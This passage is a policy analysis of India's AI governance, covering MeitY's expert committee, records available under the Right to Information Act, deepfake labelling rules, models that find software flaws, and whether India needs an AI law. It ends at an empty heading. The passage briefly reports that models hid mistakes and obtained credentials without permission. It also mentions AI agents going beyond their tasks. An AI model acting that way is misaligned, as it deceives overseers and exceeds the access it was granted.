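The comparison has limits, however, because the EU bodies have a basis in statute and advise an enforcer with powers over AI developers that no Indian body has. OpenAI and Anthropic had to take the panel's questions seriously because the Commission can fine a company that does not answer properly. If TPEC wrote the same questions, India would first need to find a law under which someone could ask them, even if the committee were fully independent.

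The EU was also slower. Its panel began work almost two years after the AI Act came into force, whereas MeitY created TPEC five months after the Guidelines proposed it. In November the panel was still deciding the scope of its first projects, so it is too early to judge its advice. The panel is not entirely separate from the people it advises, since the Commission chooses its members.

But much of what makes the EU arrangement easy to follow does not require a statute. MeitY could by memorandum require declarations of interest, announce meetings and ask the professors for a separate opinion.

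### What the public record contains

As of 6 December 2026, news and web searches show no record of a meeting of TPEC or the Group, and no minutes, report or parliamentary answer about the work of either. The only official documents they return are the memoranda and announcements from April. These searches can miss some records, including notices on MeitY's website and answers in Parliament's database of questions.

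On 29 April, sixteen days after MeitY created the Group, *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026) reported that the Group was "set to advocate" a unified legal framework for AI companies, along with broader operational rules. This is the closest thing to a sign that the Group was active. Someone in or near it evidently had plans, but the report is weak evidence that the Group's members had met, and no evidence that they had consulted the committee.

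The committee may have done work that isn't on the public record. Indian ministries often don't publish the minutes of advisory panels, and six people can exchange views by phone or e-mail without a formal meeting. The committee might also have worked on the government's consultation paper on AI. On 8 October the minister promised that paper within a month, but it is now late, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). Still, MeitY issued a press release when it created the committee and would have had good reason to publicise a first report. After almost eight months, the committee seems more likely to have produced little in writing than to have produced a lot and kept all of it quiet.

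### What the Right to Information Act would reveal

An Indian citizen could find out more through the Right to Information Act of 2005. For ten rupees, and without giving a reason, a citizen can ask a public authority for records it holds, including minutes, e-mails, opinions and advice. The authority normally has 30 days to reply. A request to MeitY could ask for the dates of the committee's meetings, attendance lists, agendas, the names of the associations' representatives and any written advice to the Group.

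MeitY should arguably be publishing some of this already. Section 4 of the Act requires public authorities to publish a list of their advisory committees and state whether the public can attend the meetings or see the minutes.

The Act allows MeitY to withhold information that would harm national security or relations with other countries, which might cover advice on AI diplomacy. MeitY can also withhold trade secrets that companies have shared. The Act also exempts cabinet papers, including records of deliberations by ministers, secretaries and other officers, until the government has made its decision and the matter is complete. MeitY could argue that this exemption covers some of the Group's papers, although the Group is not the cabinet.

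Names and declarations of interest have become harder to obtain since November 2025, when an amendment took effect that makes it easier for authorities to refuse requests for personal information. Officials can still release it if the public interest outweighs the harm, and a citizen who is refused can appeal to a more senior official and then to the Central Information Commission.

The Act covers only records that exist. If the secretary briefs the Group orally, there may be nothing to release, and officials do not have to write an explanation for the applicant. The Act also does not generally give access to the internal files of a private body such as NASSCOM. A reply that MeitY holds no minutes would still be informative, because it would mean the committee either had not met formally or had kept no record of doing so.

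### How a similar committee stalled

The government's committee on AI and copyright shows how an expert panel can lose momentum. The Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade, part of the commerce ministry, created it on 28 April 2025 to review the Copyright Act of 1957 and prepare a working paper. Like TPEC, it began with an office memorandum and drew its members from government, universities and industry, according to BananaIP's *Government of India Constitutes Committee on AI and Copyright*.

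On 8 December 2025, the DPIIT panel released its first paper, which proposed a mandatory blanket licence that would let AI developers train their systems on any copyrighted work they had accessed legally. A senior official then said that a second paper, on whether copyright can protect what AI systems generate, would follow in about two months, according to Deccan Chronicle's *DPIIT Panel To Release Second Working Paper on AI, Copyrights*. The government also told the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament, that a paper would address these questions soon, according to Thyagarajan's *Copyright Act being reviewed to address challenges posed by generative AI*.

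On 4 October 2026, Hindustan Times reported in *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* that the committee had yet to prepare its second paper, more than seven months after the deadline.

One stalled committee does not mean that TPEC will stall too. The committee that drafted the Guidelines was also a temporary panel without statutory powers, and it finished in about four months. It had a single document to write, and MeitY clearly wanted it. But the copyright committee also had a specific paper to write, which the government had publicly promised, and it still slowed down.

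TPEC has no specific document to produce and no deadline. Its ongoing duties to brief, identify and track are easy to put off when members are busy. A delay would also be harder to notice than it was with the copyright paper, which journalists could report as late because the government had said when to expect it. Nobody outside the government knows what TPEC should have delivered by now. MeitY could change this by asking the committee for one published report a year.

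### Scrutiny by Parliament

The Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, which examines MeitY's work, will probably have the best chance to find out what TPEC has done. Rediff reported on 28 October that the committee had chosen 17 subjects to review in 2026–27. They cover AI safety controls, ethical standards and guardrails for AI development, and the regulation of synthetic content. MPs could ask about TPEC under most of these headings.

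The standing committee already knows the subject, having heard from MeitY officials at five sittings between January 2025 and January 2026. It presented its report on AI on 30 March, two weeks before MeitY created TPEC and the Group, so it could not have examined either body. The report's appendices include the minutes of these hearings and of the sitting at which members adopted it, which is more than MeitY has published about its own advisers. Ministries are expected to respond to a standing committee's recommendations within three months, while TPEC has no right to a reply.

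However, the government does not have to accept the recommendations, and the review may be slow. The last one took almost fifteen months from the first hearing to the final report, and this time the standing committee has to divide its attention between AI and subjects such as semiconductors, quantum computing and electronic waste. If it works at the same pace, it may not report on AI before 2028.

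In October, MPs in another parliamentary committee asked for a public technology strategy and a new coordination body, according to Hindustan Times' *Parliamentary panel asks for a public tech strategy* (2026). Six months earlier, MeitY had set up the Group to coordinate AI policy. The MPs were concerned with the link between technology and foreign policy, so they may have considered the Group too narrow for that purpose rather than ineffective.

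The two houses as a whole have had little time for such questions. In the session from 20 July to 13 August 2026, the Lok Sabha functioned for 15% of its scheduled time and the upper house, the Rajya Sabha, for 33% (PRS Legislative Research, 2026). Disruption affects written questions less because ministers can answer them without a debate. The government made its statement on the second copyright paper in reply to a written question from one MP, Shashi Tharoor. Any member could likewise ask in writing how many times TPEC has met, who attended and what advice it has given the Group.

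## Reporting on AI capabilities, risks and gaps in the law

Two of the committee's tasks amount to giving ministers early warning. In the memorandum, MeitY asked it for "inputs on new and emerging capabilities of AI" and told it to identify "potential risks and regulatory gaps". The tasks are linked because judging whether the law covers a new system requires knowing what the system does. MeitY did not say how sure the committee should be before issuing a warning.

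The Group shares this work, but MeitY also told it to study the "need for legal amendments". On a strict reading, the committee finds the gaps and the Group decides whether to change the law. But ministers will probably want to hear the options from the committee that found the gaps, and they can easily ignore a gap reported without a suggested remedy.

### Five steps from a capability to a remedy

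Neither memorandum contains a method for finding gaps in the law. A sensible method has five steps, which an example from the Guidelines illustrates. India's Pre-Conception and Pre-Natal Diagnostic Techniques Act bans tests to determine the sex of a foetus, because some families use them to abort girls. In the Guidelines, MeitY warned that people could misuse AI radiology models to find out the sex of a foetus, and called for a review of the Act.

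| Step | What the committee would ask in this case | Who has the information |
|---|---|---|
| Establish what systems can do | How reliably can the software tell the sex from an ordinary scan? | Developers, the AI Safety Institute, university laboratories |
| Identify who could be harmed | In which districts is sex selection already common? | The health ministry, state governments |
| Find the law that applies | Does the Act cover software, or only clinics, staff and machines? | Government lawyers, outside experts |
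| Test whether the law reaches the case and officials can enforce it | Could an inspector prove what a program on a doctor's phone displayed? | State inspectors, police, courts |
| Compare remedies | Would an official clarification be enough, or does Parliament need to amend the Act? | Ministries, manufacturers, the people affected |

Developers know the most about what their systems can do, but they choose what to disclose. In September 2026 OpenAI described six cases of unexpected behaviour by its models, including hiding mistakes and obtaining credentials without permission, according to Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026). Indian officials would have had trouble discovering these cases if OpenAI had not disclosed them.

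Harm is easier to study from India, and often has to be studied there. Srinivas Padmanabhuni, a specialist in AI testing, told Business Standard that tests of foreign models should account for Indian languages, regional accents, gender, caste, religion and income. A voice assistant that understands a bank manager in Mumbai may fail to understand a farmer in Bihar, and the American company that built it may never find out. The Reserve Bank might find out if the farmer complains about a bank. For cyberattacks, the best source is CERT-In, because organisations have to report incidents to it and keep their logs for 180 days.

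Checking whether a law works in practice is the easiest step to skip, and a long list of statutes can make the law look more complete than it is. In an annex to the Guidelines, the drafting committee matched seven kinds of AI harm with the statutes that might apply. For discrimination by AI recruitment tools, it listed four laws, which cover disabled people, transgender people, members of Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, and wages. If a private employer's software marked down a Muslim applicant because of his surname, he would probably have no remedy under any of them. Even an applicant protected by one of these laws might never learn that software had rejected her, let alone why. The drafting committee called the list illustrative, so it did not claim to have checked how well the laws would work.

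Remedies range from a guidance note to an amendment or a new statute. The Guidelines advise regulators to use the least burdensome instrument that achieves the objective. This rule is reasonable if someone has checked whether the lighter remedy would achieve that objective.

### What the AI Safety Institute can contribute

The Guidelines ask the AI Safety Institute to forecast AI's effects on privacy, jobs and competition, but its tests of AI systems matter most to the committee. Without those tests, the committee has to rely on developers' claims about what their models can do.

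The institute seems to have little capacity to run such tests. The minister announced the institute in January 2025 as a "hub and spoke" organisation that the IndiaAI Mission would incubate, according to IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025). The spokes are universities and private partners that take up projects under the mission. More than a year later, the government magazine *New India Samachar* (2026) still described the institute's tools and frameworks as under development.

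This arrangement suits research that takes a year or two, such as building software to detect deepfakes. It is less suited to testing a newly released model, which requires permanent staff, computing power and, for the most useful tests, the developer's cooperation. The budget for "Safe & Trusted AI" is 205 million rupees (a little over two million US dollars) for five years, and the institute has to share it with outside research projects, so it probably cannot afford a large permanent staff.

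Outside experts were still calling for basic testing capacity in the autumn of 2026. On 1 October, the Hindustan Times opinion piece *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) treated the existing institute as though it hardly counted, and warned that if India waits, others will define what AI safety means for the developing world. A week later, Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, pointed to a lack of Indian benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks for comparing models, according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). If the institute used only foreign benchmarks, it could rate a model highly for safety in English and miss that the model gives dangerous medical advice in Marathi.

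These are opinions, not an audit, and the institute may be able to do more than it has made public. But for now the committee will probably get most of its information about the leading models from their developers and from institutes abroad.

### The incidents database and the risk framework

The Guidelines call for two tools that would make the committee's work much easier. One is a national database of incidents in which AI caused harm. The other is the India-specific risk framework, a scheme for sorting AI risks by type and seriousness.

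The drafting committee wanted the database to be "federated". Regulators and other authorised bodies would keep their own databases in a common format, and a central system would query them. Companies would report incidents voluntarily, in confidence and without the threat of penalties. The Telecommunication Engineering Centre, a government standards body, has already drafted a format for incidents in telecoms and critical digital infrastructure, and the Reserve Bank's panel on AI has proposed a reporting system for AI failures in finance, including biased decisions.

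Neither national tool seems to be ready. The Press Information Bureau's summary of 15 February 2026 listed both as work the government still had to do, and there is no sign that either has come into use since.

The drafting committee wanted evidence from the database to inform the risk framework, but its action plan schedules the framework for the short term and the working database for the medium term. On that schedule, the framework's writers will have to rely on news reports, foreign databases and any data regulators have collected for other purposes.

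A voluntary database will miss many incidents even once it is running. A bank must by law tell CERT-In that hackers have stolen customer data, but it would not have to report to the database that its software had refused loans to people from certain villages. The promise of no penalties should help, though a company may still worry about its reputation or a lawsuit. The drafting committee would also let individuals report harm, which should catch some of these cases, but only where the victims know that AI was involved.

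The drafting committee wanted a framework based on "empirical evidence of harm", which is a good way to avoid regulating imaginary problems. But it also listed loss of control over AI systems among the main risks, and the worst forms of that risk would probably cause no incidents in India until it was too late. The expert committee will have to judge such risks from tests and expert opinion, and say that it is doing so.

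### A completed example: synthetic images, video and audio

MeitY has already gone through most of these steps for AI-generated media. The current rules took effect on 20 February 2026, almost two months before TPEC existed, so the case illustrates the method but is not evidence of the committee's own work.

The ministry worried that generative AI could produce "convincing falsehoods" that damage reputations, influence elections or help fraudsters, according to LexisNexis.

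Much of the abuse of deepfakes was already illegal. Section 66D of the Information Technology Act punishes cheating by impersonation through a computer, which covers a criminal who clones a man's voice to ask his mother for money. Section 67A covers sexually explicit material, and Section 67B covers sexual material involving children. Section 66E applies less clearly. It punishes publishing an image of a person's private parts without consent, and a defendant could argue that a fabricated image does not show the victim's body.

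The bigger problem was that these sections deal with the culprit, who may be anonymous or abroad, and are usually applied after the video has spread. Platforms can act faster. Section 79 of the Act gives them a "safe harbour" from liability for what their users post, but only if they exercise due diligence, which the government defines in rules. Those rules did not require platforms to tell viewers that a clip was artificial. MeitY could fill this gap without new legislation, because section 87 lets the government make such rules, as Chambers' *Government notifies Information Technology Amendment Rules 2026* explains.

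MeitY published a draft on 22 October 2025 and the final rules on 10 February 2026. In April it proposed a further change to the label.

| | Draft, October 2025 | In force since 20 February 2026 | Proposed, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content covered | Computer-generated or altered content, broadly defined | Realistic audio and visual content; text and good-faith editing are exempt | No change |
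| Label | At least 10% of the picture, or the first 10% of an audio clip | Prominent, with no fixed size or duration | Visible for as long as the content runs |
| Time to remove content after an official order | 36 hours, as before | 3 hours | No change |

The final rules are better targeted than the draft. Mondaq's *MeitY notifies the IT Amendment Rules 2026* says the ministry responded to concerns about the definition by exempting routine editing and tools that improve accessibility or translation. For example, a teacher who brightens a photograph does not have to label it. According to Bar and Bench's *Centre amends IT Rules to regulate AI-generated content*, the rules also make clear that unlawful "information" includes synthetic content, which the older wording had left in doubt.

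Other changes are harder to defend. The law firm JSA (2026) describes the draft as mainly about labels and metadata (information embedded in a file about its origin), so people who commented on it had little reason to discuss removal deadlines. According to the unofficial guide *IT Act & Rules*, the final rules cut the deadline for obeying a court or government order to three hours, and the deadline for acting on complaints about nude or morphed images to two hours. Two hours makes sense for a fabricated nude, which does more damage with every copy and is usually easy to recognise. Three hours is harder to justify for a political parody, because a platform that could lose its safe harbour by deciding wrongly has a strong incentive to delete the content before considering the order properly. Platforms also had only ten days to prepare, which the *Summary Note* (2026) from the law firm Cyril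 Amarchand Mangaldas called "an aggressive timeline".

On 21 April, MeitY proposed that labels stay on screen throughout a video. The reason was "unsatisfactory compliance" with the existing rule, according to Vision IAS's *Govt to tighten AI labelling rules for social media over 'unsatisfactory compliance'* (2026). A continuous label would solve the problem if platforms were adding labels that vanished after two seconds. But if they were not labelling videos at all, they were already breaking the rule, and a stricter one would mainly burden those that obeyed it. A published count of how many synthetic videos carried labels, and for how long, would have shown which problem MeitY had. Industry worried about feasibility and the costs for creators, according to JSA's *Continuous AI labelling norms to raise compliance bar, costs* (2026).

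The label was a late addition to a package of amendments that MeitY had published on 30 March, and the rest of the package drew objections about free speech. One amendment would require platforms to follow the ministry's advisories, codes and guidelines to keep their safe harbour. Critics argued that this would let the government hold platforms liable for ignoring instructions that neither a legislature nor a court had examined, according to ThePrint's *Govt pitches continuous on-screen label for AI-generated content, extends public feedback deadline* (2026). However, the instructions would have to be in writing, cite a legal basis and be consistent with the Act.

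Another amendment would extend the oversight system for digital news to news that ordinary users post. Outlook Money's *MeitY Proposes Continuous Labels On AI Content* says this would bring independent news creators under government scrutiny. A reporter with a YouTube channel could then face a system designed for publishers, without a publisher's lawyers. Digital rights activists also objected to the process. They complained about the 7 April meeting on changes to the platform rules while this package was open for comment.

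Labelling a deepfake requires none of these wider powers. A good gap analysis would have dealt with them separately, so that ministers could accept the label without them. TPEC was eight days old when MeitY proposed the continuous label, and nothing public suggests that the ministry consulted the committee. TPEC could contribute next time, since DSCI's *Analysis IT Intermediary Liability and Digital Media Ethics Code Amendment Rules 2026* shows that at least one member organisation already does this kind of work.

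On 8 October the minister called deepfakes a "nuisance which can cause huge problems in society" and promised they would be a major focus of the government's consultation paper on AI, according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026).

### A harder case: models that find software flaws

Advanced AI models can now find weaknesses in software that human experts have missed. These models can help companies repair their systems, but they can also help criminals or hostile governments break in. Such attacks could do a lot of damage in India, where hundreds of millions of people depend on a few shared digital systems for payments and identity.

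Indian agencies began responding within months of TPEC's creation. IANS's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026) reported that in early July the government was in talks with the United States about access to Project Glasswing, a programme through which Anthropic offers an advanced model for cybersecurity testing. India wanted to use the model to test critical digital infrastructure. The source was a senior official, probably Krishnan, who is named in the story's keywords.

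At the end of July, Jitin Prasada, minister of state and vice-chair of the Group, told the Lok Sabha that the government was aware of AI-enabled cyber threats, according to Webindia123's *Govt steps up cybersecurity measures against AI threats, committed to safe cyberspace* (2026). CERT-In's "critical" advisory in October also covered attackers who use AI tools as weapons, according to Rediff's *India's IT Committee To Review AI Safety, Deepfakes, Cybersecurity, Semiconductor Ecosystem* (2026).

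If the Group asked TPEC whether Indian law deals adequately with this threat, the committee would first have to find out how capable the models are. If a model is reported to have found a thousand flaws, they could all be trivial, or they could give an attacker a way into every bank in the country. Finding out requires running the model on realistic copies of Indian systems, and in July India was still asking for access to the model. Without it, Ravindran and DSCI's representative could read a developer's test results critically but could not repeat the tests.

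Next, the committee would need to know which organisations run vulnerable software and how quickly they repair it. A large bank may fix a serious flaw within days, while a district hospital may have no one responsible for fixing it. CERT-In and the National Critical Information Infrastructure Protection Centre, which safeguards systems such as power grids, both know a good deal about this. Neither has a seat on the committee or the Group, though the secretary can ask CERT-In directly.

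Secrecy would make this step even harder. A list of unrepaired weaknesses in national systems would be very useful to an attacker, so the government would be right to hesitate before showing it to the representatives of three industry associations. The memorandum contains no rules on confidentiality or security clearance. The committee might have to work from a summary or leave this part of the analysis to officials.

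Section 66 of the Information Technology Act makes it an offence to break into a computer, whether or not the attacker uses AI. Section 75 extends the Act to attacks from abroad on computers in India.

The gap is in what the law requires before an attack. These sections do not require a developer to test how well its model can hack, to warn India before releasing it or to give Indian defenders access. CERT-In's reporting rule covers incidents, so it helps little with a flaw that a model has found but nobody has exploited. Most of the developers are also abroad, where an Indian order would be slow to enforce.

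The government has several possible remedies. It could keep negotiating for access, which needs no new law but depends on a foreign company and a foreign government. It could set deadlines for operators of critical systems to repair known flaws, and pay for repairs they cannot afford. CERT-In and the sectoral regulators can probably set many of these deadlines under existing powers. The government could also require developers to share test results before offering a model in India. That would probably need new legal powers, and a developer might respond by keeping its best model out of the country, which would leave Indian defenders with worse tools than their attackers.

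Business Standard's August 2026 column *Time to evaluate AI's risks to institutions amid growing strategic concerns* called frontier AI a systemic risk, both operational and geopolitical, and urged India to strengthen its evaluation and oversight. The geopolitical risk applies to defence as well as attack, because a country that relies on one foreign model to find its flaws becomes more vulnerable if it loses access. Repair deadlines and money for hospitals would help whichever model India ends up with, so they look like the best place to start.

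On 6 December, Hindustan Times reported that MeitY had attributed the delay in its consultation paper to developments in advanced AI models, amid global concern about AI and encryption. The explanation is plausible, since a proposal from early October could easily be out of date two months later. But part of TPEC's job is to tell ministers about such developments before they disrupt a timetable. No public document shows whether TPEC did not warn the ministry, or the ministry was warned and still could not keep up.

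### How to recognise good work

If one of the committee's notes to the Group became public, a reader could judge much of it without technical training. The evidence should have dates, because a test of January's models is weak evidence of what attackers can do in December. A claim like "AI can now hack banks" is too vague to help a minister. A useful note would specify the model, who tested it and when, and whether it broke into a real bank's system or a simplified copy.

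The note should also cite the law by section, so that a lawyer can check claims such as that section 66D covers a fraudster who clones a voice. A claim that "existing laws are broadly sufficient" is too vague to check, and usually means that the writer stopped at the third step.

Specific statements of uncertainty in the committee's reports are a good sign, because ministers cannot act on vague warnings that AI is evolving rapidly. For example, the committee might write that it had no access to a model, that the figures come from the developer, and that a test on an Indian payment system would settle the matter. The Group could then decide whether to pay for that test.

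Finally, a note should offer more than one remedy, including leaving the law alone, and identify who would bear the cost of each. If several notes all recommended voluntary guidelines, readers would have reason to suspect the influence of the three industry seats, whereas if they all recommended new powers for MeitY, the chair's influence would be more likely.

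## Advising on whether India needs an AI law

Whether India needs a separate AI law is the biggest regulatory question to come up since MeitY created the committee. In that time, the government has gone from saying that India does not need one to saying that it does.

### The position the committee inherited

MeitY concluded in the Guidelines that India did not need a separate law, given the current assessment of risks. It preferred to enforce existing laws, amend them where they fell short, and rely on voluntary measures for the rest. The government likewise told the Rajya Sabha on 19 December 2025 that India did not need a single law for all sectors at that stage, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026).

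It never permanently ruled out a law. In September 2025 Vaishnaw said that the parts of the framework needed for citizens' safety could become law over time, according to The Week's *India's AI safety push* (2025), but he did not say what would have to happen first.

MeitY had reason to be cautious. In March 2024 it issued an advisory telling platforms to get the government's explicit permission before deploying certain AI systems. Experts objected that this would stifle startups and that MeitY had not defined terms such as "untested" and "Indian Internet". It dropped the requirement on 15 March, according to IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI*. One official suggested to Carnegie India (2024) that the advisory was the work of another agency and that MeitY itself favoured light regulation. Others in government, including a member of the prime minister's Economic Advisory Council, wanted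 more regulation.

By the time MeitY set up the committee, Parliament's Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology had also recommended that the government explore a comprehensive law to prevent the misuse of AI. The recommendation came in the Standing Committee's March 2026 report, according to Khaitan & Co (2026), an Indian law firm.

### How the government changed its mind

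In late April a newspaper reported that the Group would advocate a unified legal framework for AI companies. Vaishnaw said much the same in public in June, telling a news agency that there was "a requirement for a new law" because the world had changed so much since Parliament passed the Information Technology Act in 2000 (exchange4media, *AI era may need a new rulebook, says Vaishnaw*, 2026). His statement reversed a reply he had given Parliament in 2023 (Azdhan, *Ashwini Vaishnaw calls for a new AI Law, reversing MeitY's own position*, 2026).

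Krishnan followed on 3 July, saying that existing law had coped with deepfakes so far, but that "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation", according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026). He added that his ministry could prepare a draft, but he could not say when it would come out. Six days later, he announced that the government would begin discussions with stakeholders and drafting, as Nadkarni wrote in August.

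Neither man has fully explained what convinced him. The age of the Information Technology Act alone doesn't explain the change, since the government still considered the Act good enough in December 2025. In July Krishnan pointed out that even the United States, once the loudest opponent of AI regulation, now restricts access to some frontier models, according to Prokerala's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026). The US restrictions may have made regulation more respectable, but they don't show that Indian law is inadequate.

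More powerful models are a more likely reason. In June a deputy governor of the Reserve Bank said that the government and regulators were occupied with models in the class of Anthropic's Mythos, according to Nadkarni. If this changed ministers' minds, they have not published the analysis behind it.

### The consultation paper and its delay

On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month and said it would "form the basis for the regulations on AI" (Aryan, 2026, *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw*). Such papers set out policy options and invite public comment before officials draft rules.

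His wording suggests that the paper was not close to completion. According to The New Indian Express, he said "I'll request the department to come out with" it, three months after Krishnan had said that drafting would begin. The paper was also going to cover many subjects, including safety, cybersecurity, deepfakes, psychological disorders, retraining for workers and social inclusion.

Vaishnaw also said that industry "has to take the primary responsibility" for AI's risks. This could mean that developers will have to pay for the harm their systems cause or, nearly the opposite, that they will mostly regulate themselves.

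At the NDTV World Summit on 23 October, he said that the risks of AI had crossed a "threshold" that called for a law, and that the consultation paper would come in the "coming weeks", according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026). At the same event a year earlier, he had said that AI "cannot be regulated simply by passing a law", according to NDTV's *India will have deepfake regulations very soon* (2025). The statements are compatible, since he still wants technical measures alongside any law, but the emphasis is very different.

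MeitY had not published the consultation paper when the month ended on 8 November. On 6 December, Hindustan Times reported the delay and MeitY's explanation that advanced AI models had developed further. The explanation is plausible, especially if new models threaten the encryption that protects payments and private messages. But models will keep improving, so the ministry could use the same excuse next year. A consultation paper also doesn't need to have all the answers. MeitY could describe what it is unsure about and ask for evidence, or publish the sections on deepfakes and compensation first.

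Even if the paper came out promptly, India would still be a long way from a working law. The government would have to read the comments, draft a bill, get it through Parliament and then write detailed rules. Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in August 2023, for example, but it takes full effect only on 13 May 2027.

### Three options

The government can enforce existing laws, amend particular laws, or pass a separate AI statute. It could also combine these options, and to some extent it already does.

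| | Enforce existing law | Amend particular laws | Pass a separate AI statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Has few duties before release; courts may hold it liable afterwards | Gets new duties on specific subjects, such as paying for training data | Might have to test models, report incidents and share results with the government |
| Company using AI | Has the same duties as when people do the work, with closer supervision | Gets clearer duties in the fields that the amendments cover | Might have to assess risky systems, keep records and explain decisions, whatever its sector |
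| Harmed person | Can use existing rights, often only by going to court | Gains rights in the fields that the amendments cover | Might gain a general right to an explanation and one place to complain |

The third column is the least certain, because MeitY has not published a draft and a statute could contain almost anything.

The previous section described a job applicant whom a private employer's software marks down because he has a Muslim surname. Better enforcement would probably not help him, because he has no clear right to enforce. An amendment to employment law could make the discrimination illegal, whether a person or a program was responsible. An AI statute could require the employer to test the software and disclose its use to applicants. But unless the statute also banned the discrimination, he might get a good explanation for his rejection but no remedy.

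### Enforcing existing law

Narendran (2026) explains in *India AI Note* that Indian law deals mostly with what AI does rather than with the technology itself. Fraud committed with a cloned voice, for example, is still fraud. This approach lets officials act quickly because they don't have to wait for Parliament.

The Reserve Bank has shown how far a regulator can go in this way. In early June it gave banks and other financial firms until the end of the month to assess their defences against cyberattacks that use frontier AI, and required their boards to approve the results. On 24 June it published draft guidance on managing the risks of models, including AI models that banks buy from other companies. Under the draft, a bank would have to deal with flaws in its credit-scoring system even if another company had built it.

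MeitY is using existing powers too. In September, ministry sources said that companies already had to report incidents in which AI agents went beyond their tasks, because these count as cyber incidents. They also said the ministry was tightening the deadlines and content requirements for these reports, according to Business Standard's *It Ministry* (2026).

The government can also influence companies as a customer. Vaishnaw plans to let only selected firms bid for AI contracts with government departments, and the departments could require safety tests in those contracts. Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) reported in November that the government may ask sectors such as defence and aerospace to prefer Indian models. Neither step obviously requires an AI law.

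Avirup Bose, a professor of competition law, supports leaving AI rules to experts in each sector. He called the need for a separate law debatable in remarks on his university's website (JGU, 2026). He worries about "regulatory clutter" because companies already face overlapping rules and a digital competition bill may add more.

However, a regulator can act only within its own field. The Reserve Bank's guidance does not help the rejected job applicant or a patient whom a hospital's AI system misdiagnoses. In fields without a strong regulator, people have to rely on the courts.

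The courts have done quite a lot. In July the Delhi High Court ordered the removal of five posts after Raghav Chadha, a member of the Rajya Sabha, complained about deepfakes and morphed images. In August the Bombay High Court told platforms to take down fabricated material about Nitin Gadkari, a Union minister. The judges also asked why platforms had no effective process to spare victims from going to court. Chadha and Gadkari are well-known politicians with access to good lawyers, but a shop assistant with the same problem would probably struggle to bring a High Court case.

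Existing law can also be hard to interpret. Manish Tewari, an MP, asked the government whether chatbots count as "intermediaries" and so qualify for the same safe harbour as social media platforms. According to Nadkarni, Prasada replied that it depends on the service, what the AI system does and which provisions apply. This is probably correct but not very helpful. If a chatbot falsely calls a teacher a criminal, neither she nor the developer can know who would win a lawsuit until a court decides.

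### Amending particular laws

Parliament could settle the chatbot question by changing a definition in the Information Technology Act. Amendments suit problems like this, where officials know which provision is unclear and can fix it without creating a new regulatory system.

Copyright is a harder case because publishers and AI developers want opposite outcomes. On 24 July the Delhi High Court declined to give the news agency ANI interim relief against OpenAI, finding provisionally that the fair dealing exception covered OpenAI's storage of ANI's articles for training. If that view holds, publishers will need an amendment to get paid, such as one creating the compulsory licence that the commerce ministry's committee proposed, while developers will be happy to keep the Copyright Act as it is.

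India's first binding duties specific to AI came from an amendment to rules rather than to an Act. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in India* notes that the February rules on synthetic content apply only to intermediaries, so they leave out most companies that develop or use AI.

Digital rights groups have objected to how MeitY makes such changes. The Internet Freedom Foundation called the proposal for continuous labels ad hoc policymaking that left companies unsure of their duties, according to CADE's *Indian digital rights group criticises latest proposed changes to IT Rules*. It had already complained that the February rules added sweeping prohibitions that were not in the draft, according to NewsClick's *New IT Rules Violate Digital Rights, Undermine Constitutional Protection for Users* (2026).

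The Global Network Initiative, an international coalition that includes technology companies and human rights groups, made a similar complaint about the package of 30 March in its *GNI Statement on India's Draft IT Amendment Rules 2026* (2026). It said the changes, which MeitY called "clarificatory and procedural", were substantive and risked expanding censorship. Nadkarni reported in April that the Editors Guild of India and DIGIPUB, which represents digital news publishers, wanted the ministry to withdraw the package unconditionally.

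These are good reasons to distrust amendments to rules, which a ministry can make without a vote in Parliament, but weaker reasons to oppose amendments to Acts, which MPs have to debate and pass. Amending Acts one at a time is slow, though, and several ministries would have to cooperate. The commerce ministry handles copyright and the labour ministry handles employment, and neither has a seat on the Group.

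### Passing a separate AI statute

A separate law would be most useful for duties that apply before anyone gets hurt. Existing statutes mostly punish harm or compensate for it afterwards, and few give an official the power to ask a developer what its newest model can do. A single statute could create that power for every sector.

Supporters of an AI law include Pavan Duggal, a technology lawyer, who calls the Information Technology Act "thoroughly inadequate" for AI and thinks the data protection law also falls short, according to NewKerala (2026). In *India's AI Reckoning*, Jain and Tiwari (2026) also want comprehensive legislation, to protect workers and make India less vulnerable to other countries' decisions about AI. Vaishnaw and Krishnan, by contrast, talk mainly about balancing safety and innovation.

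The Internet Freedom Foundation agrees with part of the case for legislation. In an article for The Wire about the Guidelines, it argued for binding duties on high-risk AI systems, stronger protection against surveillance and discrimination, and a basis in constitutional rights. It also published a report with another organisation on gaps in India's AI governance and what they mean for democracy, according to Newslaundry's *Ahead of AI summit, report raises concerns about India's AI governance* (2026). That report criticised the three-hour deadline for removing unlawful synthetic content.

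The foundation therefore wants a law that restrains the government as well as companies. The state is becoming a major user of AI. Nadkarni wrote in August that, after the February summit, ministries sent in about 762 suggestions for where to use it. A statute that made companies test their systems but exempted the police and welfare departments would not cover some of the uses that worry the foundation most.

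The best argument against a separate statute is that Parliament would have to write one set of rules for very different systems. A chatbot that recommends films and a program that reads X-rays don't need the same safeguards. In response to the first draft of the Guidelines, RegHorizon's *Comment on Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development* (2025) warned that a one-size-fits-all approach could regulate some AI applications too much and others too little. A statute would also be slow to change. If MPs defined "advanced AI" by how developers build it today, the definition might be useless by the time the law took effect.

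A short statute would avoid much of this problem. It could give the government limited powers to demand test results and incident reports from the developers of the most capable models, and leave hospitals, banks and employers to the laws that already cover them, amended where they have gaps. Foreign developers might still resist, and the law would need safeguards against officials using the powers for censorship. But it would address what existing law handles worst, and Parliament could pass it without first settling other issues, such as copyright and employment.

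### What the industry associations want

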